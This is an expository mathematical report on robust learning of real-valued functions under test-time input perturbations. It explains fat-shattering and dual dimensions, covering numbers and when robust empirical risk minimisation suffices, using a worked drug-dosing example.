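# The fat-shattering dimension as a sufficient condition for adversarially robust learning of real-valued functions

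## The learning problem and the main theorem

Adversarially robust learning is the part of statistical learning theory on predictors whose inputs an adversary may alter after training. Most of its theorems concern classifiers, which choose between two labels. A real-valued predictor instead returns a number, such as a price or a dose, and is robust if that number stays close to the correct one however the adversary alters the input. A learner can fit a family of functions robustly from a finite number of examples if the family's fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale. This dimension measures how freely the functions in the family can vary at a given scale.

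Attias and Hanneke (2022) proved a first version of this in June of that year, in *Adversarially Robust Learning of Real-Valued Functions*. For average error, when no function in the family fits the data well, they could only bring the learner's error down to about the square root of the best achievable error. Attias and Hanneke (2023) established learnability in that case too, in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability of Real-Valued Functions*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning a year later. Their May 2024 revision corrects the definition of a sample compression scheme, the device in the proof that rebuilds a predictor from a few training examples. Arvind Ramaswami pointed out the mistake, and Attias and Hanneke say the correction does not affect the proofs.

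The learning problem and main theorem are modeled on an earlier result for two-valued functions. *VC Classes Are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) showed that the standard condition for ordinary classification also suffices for robust classification.

### An adversary who shifts the input

Suppose a program recommends a drug dose, as a fraction of the maximum dose, from a patient's recorded weight. One patient weighs 70 kg, and the right dose is 0.5. Someone can alter the recorded weight by up to 1 kg in either direction, so the program may receive any weight from 69 to 71 kg.

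The perturbation map U assigns to each input x the set U(x) of inputs the adversary may put in its place. Here U(70) is the interval from 69 to 71. Attias and Hanneke require only that x belong to U(x), so the adversary can always leave the input alone. U(x) may be infinite, it need not be a ball around x, and it can be quite different for two neighbouring inputs.

The robust loss of a predictor h on an example (x, y) is its largest loss over all inputs in U(x), measured against the original label y:

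$$\sup_{z \in U(x)} |h(z) - y|^p, \qquad 1 \le p < \infty.$$

With p = 1 this is the worst absolute error, with p = 2 the worst squared error. (The supremum is the maximum wherever a maximum exists.)

Two dosing rules can agree on the untouched record but differ in robust loss. The first divides the weight by 140, which gives 0.5 at 70 kg and about 0.507 at 71 kg, so its worst absolute error for this patient is about 0.007. The second gives 0.5 up to 70 kg and 0.8 above that. Both have zero ordinary error, but the second has a robust loss of 0.3 because the adversary can raise the recorded weight slightly above 70 kg.

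Some robust loss may be unavoidable, however much training data there is. Suppose a second patient weighs 71.5 kg and needs a dose of 0.7. The adversary can change both patients' recorded weights to 71, and the program must return the same dose for both, so it is off by at least 0.1 for one of them. In general, if two examples have labels y and y′ and a perturbation in common, every predictor has an absolute robust loss of at least |y − y′|/2 on one of them.

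### Learning from a finite sample

An unknown probability distribution D over pairs (x, y) represents the patient population. The learner receives a training sample of m pairs drawn independently from D and returns a predictor. The goal is a predictor with low expected robust loss on a new draw from D, and low loss on the training sample matters only as a means to that goal.

No learner can do well on every distribution D, so the theory compares the learner with the best function in a fixed class H. In the realizable setting, some function in H fits D to a stated tolerance, and the learner must do about as well. The agnostic setting drops that assumption and requires the learner's expected loss to be within a small margin of the best in H.

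The accuracy ε is the amount by which the predictor's error may exceed the best error in H, and δ is the maximum allowed probability that the learner fails because it drew an unlucky sample. The sample complexity is the smallest sample size m with which some learner, for every distribution allowed by the setting, achieves accuracy ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the learner must have at least a 99% chance of finding a predictor whose error is within 0.05 of the best in H. A guarantee of this form is called PAC, for "probably approximately correct", and H is learnable if the sample complexity is finite for every ε and δ above zero.

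A proper learner must return a function from H, while an improper learner may return any function, such as a majority vote or median of several functions from H, even if the result lies outside H. This distinction has little effect on what a learner can achieve in ordinary classification, but a large effect under adversarial perturbation.

The obvious proper learner is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which returns the function in H with the smallest average loss on the training sample. The usual justification is uniform convergence, which means that training loss and expected loss are close for all functions in H at once. If they differ by at most g, then the expected loss of ERM's function is at most g above its training loss. Its training loss is no higher than that of the best function in H, whose training loss is at most g above its own expected loss. The expected loss of ERM's function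 is therefore within 2g of the best in H.

For two-valued functions, the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) determines whether this works. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of labels. For example, thresholds on a line return 0 up to some cut-off point t and 1 beyond it. A single input can receive either label, since t can be on either side of it. But for two inputs a < b, no threshold gives 1 to a and 0 to b, so the VC dimension of thresholds is 1. The number of adjustable parameters is a poor guide to the VC dimension. For instance, classifiers that take the sign of a sine wave with one free frequency have infinite VC dimension.

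Ordinary, non-robust classification with a class of VC dimension d needs, up to a universal constant, d/ε + log(1/δ)/ε examples in the realizable setting and d/ε² + log(1/δ)/ε² in the agnostic setting. For thresholds (d = 1) with ε = δ = 0.01, this is about 560 and 56,000 examples, times the constant. For years nobody knew how close robust classification could come to these rates. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, achieved linear dependence on d, and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that the ordinary rates hold for robust classification in both settings.

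Robust ERM is the same rule with the robust loss in place of the ordinary one. For labels −1 and 1, it returns

$$\hat f \in \arg\min_{f \in H} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sup_{z \in U(x_i)} \mathbb{1}\{ f(z) \neq y_i \},$$

where the indicator is 1 if the classifier errs at z and 0 otherwise. Montasser treats this as the idealised form of adversarial training, in which engineers fit a neural network to the worst perturbations they can find of its training inputs. It would be natural to hope that a finite VC dimension justifies robust ERM as it justifies ERM. It does not: uniform convergence can fail for the robust loss, and for some classes of VC dimension 1 no proper learner succeeds at all.

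### Two goals for a real-valued predictor

A binary prediction is either right or wrong, but learning real-valued functions requires a definition of what it means for predictions to be "close" to the true values over a whole population. Attias and Hanneke use two such definitions.

One goal is a small average. In regression with the robust ℓp loss, the learner must return a predictor ĥ that satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

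$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sup_{z\in U(x)}|\hat h(z)-y|^p\Big] \;\le\; \inf_{h\in H}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sup_{z\in U(x)}|h(z)-y|^p\Big]+\varepsilon.$$

The other goal, (η, β)-regression, is a small error on nearly every example. Here η is the error allowed to the comparison function and β is extra slack for the learner. If some function in H stays within η of the label on every example and under every perturbation, the learner must achieve

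$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sup_{z\in U(x)}|\hat h(z)-y| \ge \eta+\beta\Big] \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

With η = 0.05, β = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, the dosing program must be within 0.06 of the right dose for at least 98% of patients, whatever the adversary does to their records. In the agnostic version, let p be the smallest share of examples on which a function in H misses by η. The learner may miss by η + β on a share of at most p + ε.

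Two predictors with the same average absolute error can look very different under the pointwise goal:

| Worst error under perturbation | Average, p = 1 | Average, p = 2 | Share off by 0.05 or more | Share off by 0.03 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 on every example | 0.04 | 0.0016 | 0% | 100% |
| 0 on 96% of examples, 1 on 4% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 4% | 4% |

Which predictor is better depends on the use. A hospital should prefer the one in the first row if it can tolerate a dose error of 0.04 but not giving a patient the maximum dose instead of none. If any error above 0.03 is harmful, the second predictor is better, because it fails for one patient in 25 while the first fails for everyone.

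A bound on the fraction of examples with large errors gives only a crude bound on the average error, and vice versa. If at most 2% of examples are off by 0.06 or more, the average absolute error is at most 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08, because no error can exceed 1. Conversely, by Markov's inequality, an average absolute error of 0.04 implies only that at most 80% of examples are off by 0.05 or more. Attias and Hanneke therefore prove separate theorems for the two goals.

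An error of exactly η counts as a miss, so with η = 0 even a perfect predictor would miss on every example. The theorems take η strictly between 0 and 1. The slack β was added after the June 2022 version, which required the learner to meet the tolerance η itself. The algorithm in that version needed functions within η/4 of the training labels, but the assumption that some function is within η does not guarantee that such functions exist. Using separate parameters for the comparison function and the learner fixes this problem.

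### The theorem

For real-valued functions the fat-shattering dimension takes over the role of the VC dimension. At scale γ, fat(H, γ) is the largest number of inputs on which functions in H can lie at least γ above or below fixed reference values in every combination. In words, the main result is this:

> Let H be a class of functions with values between 0 and 1 such that fat(H, γ) is finite for every γ > 0. Then for every perturbation map U, a learner can robustly learn H from finitely many examples. This holds in both the realizable and agnostic settings, for the expected robust ℓp loss and for (η, β)-regression.

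The learner is improper in general. Attias and Hanneke also give a proper learner for convex classes, which contain every weighted average of their members.

The theorem is strong mainly because it holds for every U. Earlier work had covered finite perturbation sets, where uniform convergence still holds. For two-valued functions and at most k perturbations per input, Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour had obtained a sample size of about d·log(k)/ε with a single run of robust ERM. That bound gives no guarantee in the dosing example, because an interval contains infinitely many weights. In the bounds of Attias and Hanneke, the sample size depends on the fat-shattering dimension of the class, a dual version of that dimension, and the desired accuracy and confidence, but not on the number of perturbations. The dual dimension needs no separate assumption, because it is finite whenever the fat-shattering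 dimension is.

The fat-shattering dimension must be finite at each fixed scale γ, but it may grow without limit as γ shrinks. The sample-size bound for a given task involves only scales tied to the required accuracy: a constant multiple of β in (η, β)-regression, and a constant multiple of ε/p for the average loss. The theorem assumes finiteness at every scale because learnability means success at every accuracy. Someone who needs doses accurate only to within 0.05 can work with the dimension at the corresponding scale.

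The proof assumes that a single function h* in H is robustly within η of the target at every input in the distribution's support. The June 2022 definition of η-realizability, taken literally, requires only that for each input in the support, some function in H is robustly within η of the target there. This would allow a different function for each input, and the theorem would then be false. For example, let H be the constant functions, which have fat-shattering dimension 1 at small scales, and let the adversary do nothing. For any target and any single input, some constant matches the target at that input, so every target would be realizable, but no learner can learn every function on an infinite domain. The revised text therefore requires the distribution to be "uniformly" realizable.

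The condition is sufficient for a class to be robustly learnable, but Attias and Hanneke leave open whether it is necessary. They point out that a finite VC dimension is known not to be necessary in the two-valued case.

### What the model assumes

The learner must know U because the construction repeatedly calls robust ERM, which searches for the worst perturbation of each training input. In the dosing example, the designers must know in advance that the record can be off by at most 1 kg. If the true limit is 3 kg, the guarantee does not cover errors above 1 kg. The theorem bounds the number of examples needed, not the computing time. Finding a worst perturbation may be very hard for a complicated U, and Attias and Hanneke leave computational questions for later work.

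The training examples are independent and come from the same distribution as the test examples. The adversary acts only at test time. Learning from training data that an attacker has corrupted is a different problem, with its own literature going back to models of malicious noise from the 1980s.

Values lie between 0 and 1. This is mostly a choice of units, but the units affect the bounds. For losses on a range from 0 to M, Attias and Hanneke multiply the generalisation bound by pMᵖ and evaluate the fat-shattering dimension at a scale of ε/(pMᵖ) instead of ε/p. If doses run up to 50 mg and the loss is squared error, pMᵖ is 2 × 50² = 5,000. An accuracy of ε = 1 squared milligram is then a fine tolerance relative to the range, and the dimension is evaluated at a scale of 1/5,000.

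The assumption most open to dispute is that the label stays fixed under perturbation. If someone edits the record of a 70 kg patient to read 71, the patient still needs the dose for 70 kg, so the original label is the right standard. But if the patient has actually gained a kilogram, the right dose has changed too. A rival definition of robustness covers such cases by comparing h(z) with the target's value at z instead of the label at x.

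The two definitions can assign different losses even to a perfect rule. Suppose the correct dose is exactly the weight divided by 140. Under the rival definition, that rule has zero loss because it agrees with itself at every z. Under the fixed-label definition, it has a robust loss of 1/140, about 0.007, for every patient, and the distribution is η-realizable by this rule only for η above 1/140. Realizability in the sense of the theorem therefore requires some function in H that is both accurate and nearly constant across each set U(x). If the correct answer changes sharply within these sets, no such function exists, and only the agnostic guarantee applies.

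## Computing the fat-shattering dimension of a class and its dual

The fat-shattering dimension depends only on the class H and the scale γ, not on the perturbation map U, so one calculation applies to every adversary. For many classes, this calculation takes only a few lines.

A class H γ-shatters the inputs x₁, …, xₘ if there are reference values r₁, …, rₘ such that, for every way of marking each input "high" or "low", some function h in H satisfies

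$$h(x_i)\ge r_i+\gamma \ \text{ at the high inputs},\qquad h(x_i)\le r_i-\gamma \ \text{ at the low inputs}.$$

fat(H, γ) is the size of the largest set that H γ-shatters, or infinity if there are such sets of every size. Each input can have its own reference value, but that value must stay the same for all 2ᵐ patterns of marks. The requirement gets easier as γ shrinks, so the dimension can only grow. For two-valued functions and any γ up to 1/2 it equals the VC dimension, because a reference value of 1/2 leaves a margin of 1/2 on both sides.

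The class H can be written as a table with one row for each function h, one column for each input x, and h(x) in the cell where they meet. Exchanging rows and columns gives the dual class, in which each input x acts as a function that takes h to h(x). fat*(H, γ) is the fat-shattering dimension of this transposed table. Equivalently, it is the largest k for which there are functions h₁, …, hₖ, each with its own reference value, such that every pattern of high and low values occurs at some input. For three dosing rules to meet this condition, there would have to be one body weight at which all three give a high dose, another at which all three give a low dose, and six more for the mixed patterns. Attias and Hanneke need the dual dimension because their learner reduces a large collection of predictors to a smaller one, and their sample-size bounds multiply it by fat(H, γ).

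Shattering m inputs takes at least 2ᵐ different functions, and shattering k functions in the dual takes at least 2ᵏ different inputs. Much of the reasoning below uses these two bounds.

Published values of the dimension depend on the margin in the definition, which varies between papers. *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) uses a margin of γ/2, whereas Attias and Hanneke use γ. The dimension it reports at 0.05 is therefore fat(H, 0.025) in the notation used here, which for one of the classes below is 21, while fat(H, 0.05) is 11. *Primal and Dual Combinatorial Dimensions* (Kleer and Simon, 2021) differs less. It requires low values to be strictly below rᵢ − γ, which can lower the dimension by one when the points can be shattered with a margin of exactly γ but no more.

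### Four classes at γ = 0.05

The general formulas hold for γ up to 1/2, and n is the number of coordinates of the input.

| Class | fat(H, γ) | At 0.05 | fat*(H, γ) | At 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constants between 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1-Lipschitz, [0,1] to [0,1] | ⌊1/(2γ)⌋ + 1 | 11 | ⌊log₂(⌊1/(2γ)⌋ + 1)⌋ | 3 |
| Nondecreasing, [0,1] to [0,1] | ⌊1/(2γ)⌋ | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear, weights and inputs in the unit ball | min(n, ⌊1/γ²⌋) | 400 if n ≥ 400 | min(n, ⌊1/γ²⌋) | 400 if n ≥ 400 |

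The class of constant functions can shatter one input. With reference value 0.5, the constant 0.55 is high and 0.45 is low. The class cannot shatter two inputs a and b. If a constant c is high at a and low at b, then r_a + γ ≤ c ≤ r_b − γ, so r_b exceeds r_a by at least 2γ. The opposite pattern requires r_a to exceed r_b by at least 2γ, and both cannot hold. In the dual, the inputs cannot shatter even one function, because a constant cannot be high at one input and low at another.

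**1-Lipschitz functions.** These are functions whose value changes by at most |x − x′| between x and x′. Suppose the class shatters two inputs x and x′ with reference values r and r′, where r ≥ r′ (otherwise swap the names). Some function is high at x and low at x′, so it drops by at least

$$(r+\gamma)-(r'-\gamma)\;\ge\;2\gamma .$$

The inputs must therefore be at least 2γ = 0.1 apart, and an interval of length 1 contains at most 11 such points. The points 0, 0.1, …, 1 can be shattered. To show this, we set every reference value to 0.5, choose 0.45 or 0.55 at each point as the pattern requires, and join the values with straight lines. No line is steeper than 0.1/0.1 = 1.

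For the dual, suppose k functions produce all 2ᵏ patterns of high and low values, each at a different input. For any two of these inputs, at least one function is high at one and low at the other. That function changes by at least 0.1 between them, so the inputs are at least 0.1 apart. At most 11 inputs can be this far apart, so 2ᵏ ≤ 11 and k is at most 3.

Three functions do achieve it. List the eight patterns in Gray-code order, in which neighbours differ in one digit: 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. Place them at the inputs 0, 0.1, …, 0.7. Let the i-th function equal 0.55 where the i-th digit is 1 and 0.45 where it is 0, with straight lines in between and a constant value after 0.7. Each function is 1-Lipschitz for the same reason as before. (Any other order would also work, but the Gray code gives the fewest changes of value.)

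The same argument works for other slopes and domains. Suppose H is the class of dosing rules for patients between 40 and 120 kg in which the dose changes by at most 0.02 per kilogram. A dose change of 0.1 requires a weight difference of at least 5 kg, so the largest shattered set in this range has 17 weights, and fat(H, 0.05) = 17. Since 2⁴ ≤ 17 < 2⁵, the dual dimension is 4. Any subclass of H, such as the rules that a particular program can represent, has dimensions no larger than these.

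**Nondecreasing functions.** These can jump, so the distance between inputs no longer matters. The limit comes from the range of values instead. Let x₁ < … < xₘ be shattered inputs. A function that is high at xᵢ and low at xᵢ₊₁ satisfies

$$r_i+\gamma\;\le\;h(x_i)\;\le\;h(x_{i+1})\;\le\;r_{i+1}-\gamma ,$$

so the reference values rise by at least 2γ at each step. The lowest is at least γ and the highest at most 1 − γ, since all function values lie between 0 and 1. Together these give 2γm ≤ 1, or m ≤ 10. To shatter ten inputs, use the reference values 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95. At the i-th input the function then takes the value (i − 1)/10 or i/10, and every such choice is nondecreasing.

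The dual class cannot shatter two functions h₁ and h₂. Shattering them would require an input a where h₁ is high and h₂ is low, and an input b where h₁ is low and h₂ is high. Since h₁ is nondecreasing, a would have to lie to the right of b, but since h₂ is nondecreasing, a would also have to lie to the left of b, which is impossible. The dual class can shatter the single function h(x) = x, which is low at 0 and high at 1, so the dual dimension is 1.

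**Linear functions.** These are the functions h(x) = ⟨w, x⟩, where the weight vector w and the input x both have length at most 1. Their fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is at most 1/γ², however many coordinates x has. *Estimation of Bounds on Potential Outcomes For Decision Making* (2019) adapts Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor's proof, which compares two estimates of the same sum.

Write σᵢ = 1 for a high input and −1 for a low one. Shattering gives a weight vector w with σᵢ(⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − rᵢ) ≥ γ for every i. Adding these m inequalities gives

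$$\Big\langle w,\ \sum_{i=1}^m \sigma_i x_i\Big\rangle \;\ge\; m\gamma+\sum_{i=1}^m \sigma_i r_i .$$

Reversing all the marks changes the sign of the last sum, so the sum is nonnegative for σ or for its opposite. Since w has length at most 1, the vector Σσᵢxᵢ has length at least mγ for that pattern. Its length is the same for the opposite pattern, so this bound holds for every pattern. If each σᵢ is chosen by an independent fair coin flip, the cross terms average to zero and the expected squared length is Σ‖xᵢ‖² ≤ m, so some pattern gives a length of at most √m. Hence mγ ≤ √m, so m ≤ 1/γ² = 400.

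The bound is exact when there are at least 400 coordinates. The inputs can be 400 perpendicular unit vectors xᵢ, with every reference value zero. For any choice of signs σᵢ, the vector w = 0.05·Σσᵢxᵢ has length 0.05·√400 = 1 and gives the value 0.05σᵢ at xᵢ. With n < 400 coordinates, the dimension is n. It can't be larger because any n + 1 inputs satisfy a relation Σaᵢxᵢ = 0 with the aᵢ not all zero. Marking the inputs high where aᵢ is positive and low where it is negative requires Σaᵢrᵢ < 0. The opposite marking requires Σaᵢrᵢ > 0, so the same reference values can't allow both.

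The same proof covers the dual, because swapping w and x leaves ⟨w, x⟩ unchanged, so the table equals its transpose. The robust learning theorem assumes values between 0 and 1, so we rescale the functions to (1 + ⟨w, x⟩)/2 before applying it. This halves every gap, so both dimensions at γ = 0.05 fall to 1/(4γ²) = 100.

### Why the scale matters

The pseudo-dimension is an older measure with no scale parameter γ. Like the fat-shattering dimension, it uses one reference value per input, but a function only has to be at or above that value on inputs labeled high and below it on inputs labeled low, by any margin, however small. It is the limit of fat(H, γ) as γ goes to zero.

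The pseudo-dimension, which counts arbitrarily small differences, is infinite for both the Lipschitz and the nondecreasing functions. Take any m inputs in [0,1], and let s be the smallest distance between two of them. The values 0.5 + s/2 and 0.5 − s/2 differ by only s, so a 1-Lipschitz function can take either value at each input, in any pattern. Similarly, a nondecreasing function can pass above or below m increasing reference values spaced 1/m apart, in any pattern.

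At a fixed scale γ, the fat-shattering dimension of the Lipschitz class is finite. It is 3 at γ = 0.25, 11 at γ = 0.05 and 101 at γ = 0.005. A learner that must predict only to within a few hundredths can ignore the tiny oscillations that make the pseudo-dimension infinite. Both classes are learnable, but a learning theorem that required a finite pseudo-dimension would exclude them.

Alon, Ben-David and colleagues give an even simpler example in *Scale-sensitive Dimensions, Uniform Convergence, and Learnability* (1997). Their class contains every function on the positive integers whose value at x lies between 0 and e⁻ˣ. An input can be in a shattered set only if e⁻ˣ ≥ 2γ, so the dimension is ⌊ln(1/(2γ))⌋, which is 2 at γ = 0.05. The pseudo-dimension is again infinite, because the functions' values can vary independently at every integer.

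### From shattering to covering numbers

Proofs usually replace an infinite class with a finite list of representatives and argue about the list, rather than using shattering directly. A list covers H to within t in the supremum norm if every h in H has a representative g on the list with |h(x) − g(x)| ≤ t at every input x. The covering number is the length of the shortest such list. For the constant functions with values in [0, 1] and t = 0.05, the covering number is 10, with representatives 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95.

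On a domain of 100 inputs, covering all functions with values between 0 and 1 to within 0.05 takes 10¹⁰⁰ representatives, because each input independently needs ten levels. For nondecreasing functions, about 4.3 × 10¹² representatives are enough, because rounding each value to the nearest level keeps the function nondecreasing, and only that many nondecreasing sequences of length 100 exist on ten levels. With n inputs, the number of these sequences grows like n⁹, while covering all functions takes 10ⁿ representatives.

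A similar saving is available for every class whose fat-shattering dimension is finite at the relevant scale. Rudelson and Vershynin (2004), in *Combinatorics of random processes and sections of convex bodies*, proved that on a domain of n points, for 0 < t < 1/2 and any exponent θ between 0 and 1, the covering number N satisfies

$$\log N \;\le\; C\,v\,\log\!\Big(\frac{n}{v\,t}\Big)\,\log^{\theta}\!\Big(\frac{2n}{v}\Big),\qquad v=\mathrm{fat}(H,\,c\,\theta\,t).$$

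Here C and c are universal constants. Rudelson and Vershynin measure the full gap between high and low values, which is 2γ in this report's notation, and c absorbs the factor of 2. A smaller θ improves the dependence on n, but it also lowers the scale at which the dimension v must be finite, so v may grow.

The covering bound requires a finite domain. Rudelson and Vershynin give the example of the functions that equal 1 on one of the intervals from 1/2 to 1, from 1/4 to 1/2, from 1/8 to 1/4 and so on, and 0 elsewhere. Any two of these functions differ by 1 at some input, so no finite set of functions approximates all of them to within less than 1/2 at every input. The class cannot shatter three inputs, though, because at most two of its functions equal 1 at any input. The robust learner applies the bound to the dual class, whose members are the perturbed inputs and whose domain is a finite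 set of predictors.

Alon and colleagues obtained a bound in which log N grows like log² n, and asked whether the exponent 2 was necessary. Rudelson and Vershynin reduced it to any number above 1 and left open whether 1 itself was possible. In 2026, Aiyer and colleagues proved that if fat(H, γ) is finite at every γ, then log N grows no faster than log n at every fixed scale. Their constant includes an unspecified dependence on the scale and the dimension. A finite sample-size calculation needs that dependence explicitly, and the bound of Rudelson and Vershynin provides it.

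### Learning without an adversary

Without adversarial perturbations, a function class is agnostically learnable if and only if its fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale. Kearns and Schapire introduced the dimension for a problem in which labels are 0 or 1 and the learner must estimate the probability of a 1. They showed that learning is impossible if the dimension is infinite at some scale, but could not prove the converse.

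Bartlett, Long and Williamson (1994), in *Fat-Shattering and the Learnability of Real-Valued Functions*, proved that when labels have added noise satisfying mild restrictions, a class is learnable if and only if its fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale γ. Under somewhat different restrictions, which Gaussian noise satisfies, polynomially many examples suffice if and only if the dimension grows polynomially in 1/γ. They proved analogous results for the agnostic setting. The "only if" part depends on the noise, because an exact real-valued label can encode which function produced it.

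Alon and colleagues proved the converse that Kearns and Schapire had left open, and did so for agnostic learning. Their main theorem is that uniform convergence holds, at a rate that does not depend on the distribution, if and only if fat(H, γ) is finite for every γ > 0. ERM then succeeds as well, so it learns all four classes above when there is no adversary, including the two with infinite pseudo-dimension.

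The theorem of Alon and colleagues lost a constant factor in the scale. If the dimension is finite at γ, their proof gives convergence to within at most 24γ. Aiyer and colleagues found the exact relation. In the convention used here, the following are equivalent for a class of bounded functions:

- fat(H, γ′) is finite for every γ′ > γ;
- training and expected averages eventually agree to within 2γ, plus an arbitrarily small amount, for all functions at once;
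- a learner can come within γ of the best mean absolute error in H, again plus an arbitrarily small amount.

The factor matters when a class has finite dimension only above some scale. If that scale is 0.01, a learner can get within about 0.01 of the best error, whereas a convergence bound of 24γ would give 0.24.

Under adversarial perturbation, a proof that finite fat-shattering dimension suffices for learning can no longer rely on uniform convergence. Finite dimension is also no longer necessary in general, since for some perturbation maps a class with infinite dimension is robustly learnable.

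### How large the dual dimension can be

For some classes the dual is hard to compute directly. Kleer and Simon give a general bound in terms of the original dimension, which Attias and Hanneke use in the form

$$\mathrm{fat}^*(H,\gamma)\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\gamma}\,2^{\,\mathrm{fat}(H,\gamma/2)+1}.$$

The exponential comes from an argument by Assouad for two-valued functions. Suppose the dual class shatters 2ᵏ functions, meaning that every pattern of highs and lows on them occurs at some input. Label these functions with the 2ᵏ binary strings of length k. For each position j, some input makes exactly the functions with a 1 in position j high. The original class shatters these k inputs, because every string of highs and lows is the label of some function. If the dual class shattered 2ᵈ⁺¹ functions, the original class would therefore shatter d + 1 inputs, which is more than its VC dimension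 d allows, so the dual VC dimension satisfies d* ≤ 2ᵈ⁺¹ − 1.

For real-valued functions, the argument must also handle the reference values, which belong to the functions in the dual but must belong to the inputs in the original class. The exchange works if all the functions have the same reference value. Kleer and Simon therefore round each reference value to the nearest multiple of γ, which reduces the margin from γ to no less than γ/2. At most ⌈1/γ⌉ − 1 different values remain, so at least a fraction 1/(⌈1/γ⌉ − 1) of the functions (one in 19 for γ = 0.05) have the same value, and Assouad's argument applies to them. The factor 1/γ and the smaller scale γ/2 both come from the rounding.

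The bound implies that if a class has finite fat-shattering dimension at every scale, so does its dual. The converse also holds, because transposing the table again restores the original class. *From learnable objects to learnable random objects* (2025) uses the equivalent statement that the dual of an agnostically learnable class is agnostically learnable.

The bound can be useless as an estimate of the dual dimension, though. For the Lipschitz class, fat(H, 0.025) is 21, so the formula gives 20 × 2²² ≈ 84 million, ignoring constants, while the true dual dimension is 3. Using 84 million in a sample-size bound would vastly overstate the data needed to learn this simple class of functions on an interval.

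The bound can sometimes be sharpened, because the proof depends only on the largest number of inputs that H can shatter at scale γ/2 with a single reference value for all of them, which may be much smaller than fat(H, γ/2). For nondecreasing functions that number is 1, since no such function can be above a fixed level at one input and below it at a later one. The bound is then 19 × (2² − 1) = 57, compared with about 42 million from the cruder formula and a true value of 1. The bound for the Lipschitz class does not improve, because the construction above already used 0.5 as the reference value at every input.

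The exponential gap can occur when a small number of functions is defined on a very large set of inputs. One example has 2ʳ functions with values 0 and 1, and one input for each subset of the functions. At that input, the functions in the subset equal 1 and the others equal 0. Every pattern of values across the functions therefore occurs at some input, so the dual dimension is 2ʳ. The original dimension is r, because shattering r + 1 inputs would take 2ʳ⁺¹ functions. For r = 5, this gives 32 functions on about 4.3 billion inputs, with dimension 5 and dual dimension 32. *An Agnostic Sample Compression Scheme for Squared Loss of Near-Linear Size* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2026) gives an explicit finite class with this separation at every scale up to 1/2.

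Lipschitz functions on an interval cannot show such a gap, because the interval contains too few inputs that the functions can separate at the given scale. Adding coordinates does not change this. On the cube [0,1]ⁿ, with distance measured by the largest coordinate difference, the 1-Lipschitz functions have dimension 11ⁿ at γ = 0.05 and dual dimension ⌊n·log₂ 11⌋. With ten coordinates these are about 26 billion and 34, so the difficulty comes almost entirely from the original dimension.

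Kleer and Simon also show that the factor 1/γ is necessary, contrary to an earlier belief that Assouad's inequality carries over unchanged to real-valued functions. For every d ≥ 2, they construct a class of pseudo-dimension d whose dual has fat-shattering dimension k·2ᵈ at scale 1/(2k) for every positive integer k. With d = 2 and γ = 0.05, the dual's dimension is 40. They also construct a class of pseudo-dimension 1 whose dual has fat-shattering dimension k + 2 at scale 1/(2k) for every k ≥ 2. At γ = 0.05 this dimension is 12, while Assouad's inequality would allow at most 3. It grows without limit as γ shrinks, so the dual of a class with pseudo-dimension 1 can have infinite pseudo-dimension, even though the dual's fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale.

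## When minimising robust training error is enough, and when it fails

The dual dimension matters only for learners more elaborate than robust ERM, and many classes do not need such learners. The first thing to check is therefore whether robust ERM works for the given class H and perturbation map U.

The robust absolute losses (p = 1) of the functions in H form a class, with one function of (x, y) for each h in H. As in ordinary learning, robust ERM comes within 2g of the best function in H if these losses converge uniformly to within g. By the theorem of Alon and colleagues, such uniform convergence holds for every distribution if and only if the class of robust losses has finite fat-shattering dimension at every scale. But this dimension depends on U as well as H, and it can be infinite even if H has dimension 1. Uniform convergence is guaranteed if H has a finite cover over the whole domain,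 if H has finite fat-shattering dimension and each U(x) is finite with a common bound on its size, or if the predictors are linear and the attack has bounded norm.

### A finite cover over the whole domain

Suppose a finite list of functions covers H to within t in the supremum norm, at every input an adversary might produce. Take any h in H and its representative g. For every z in U(x),

$$|h(z)-y|\;\le\;|g(z)-y|+t\;\le\;L_g(x,y)+t .$$

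Taking the supremum over z gives L_h ≤ L_g + t, and the same argument with h and g exchanged gives L_g ≤ L_h + t. The robust loss therefore moves by at most t when g replaces h, however large or strange U(x) is. (For the p-th power of the error it moves by at most pt, because |aᵖ − bᵖ| ≤ p|a − b| for numbers between 0 and 1.)

It remains to control the N functions on the list. Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far an average of independent values in [0,1] strays from its expectation. Applied to all N representatives together, it gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, a gap between training and expected robust loss of at most

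$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

For an arbitrary h in H the gap is larger by at most 2t, since replacing h with its representative changes each of the two averages by at most t. With t = ε/8, robust ERM is within ε of the best function in H as soon as

$$m\;\ge\;\frac{8}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}.$$

The 1-Lipschitz functions from [0,1] to [0,1] have such a cover. Let 1/t be a whole number, and cut the domain into 1/t intervals of length t and the range into 1/t levels of height t. On each interval, replace h with the middle of the level that contains its value at the interval's midpoint. Within the interval h differs from its midpoint value by at most t/2, and the rounding adds at most another t/2, so the total error is at most t. Between neighbouring midpoints h changes by at most t, so the level rises by one, falls by one or stays the same. A starting level and 1/t −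 1 such steps determine the representative, which gives

$$N\;\le\;\frac1t\cdot 3^{\,1/t-1}.$$

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, t is 0.0125 and ln N is about 91, so about 77,000 examples are enough. This number is the same whether the adversary can shift the input by 0.01 or replace it with any other input. But the learned function is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best function in the class, and even that function may do badly against the second adversary.

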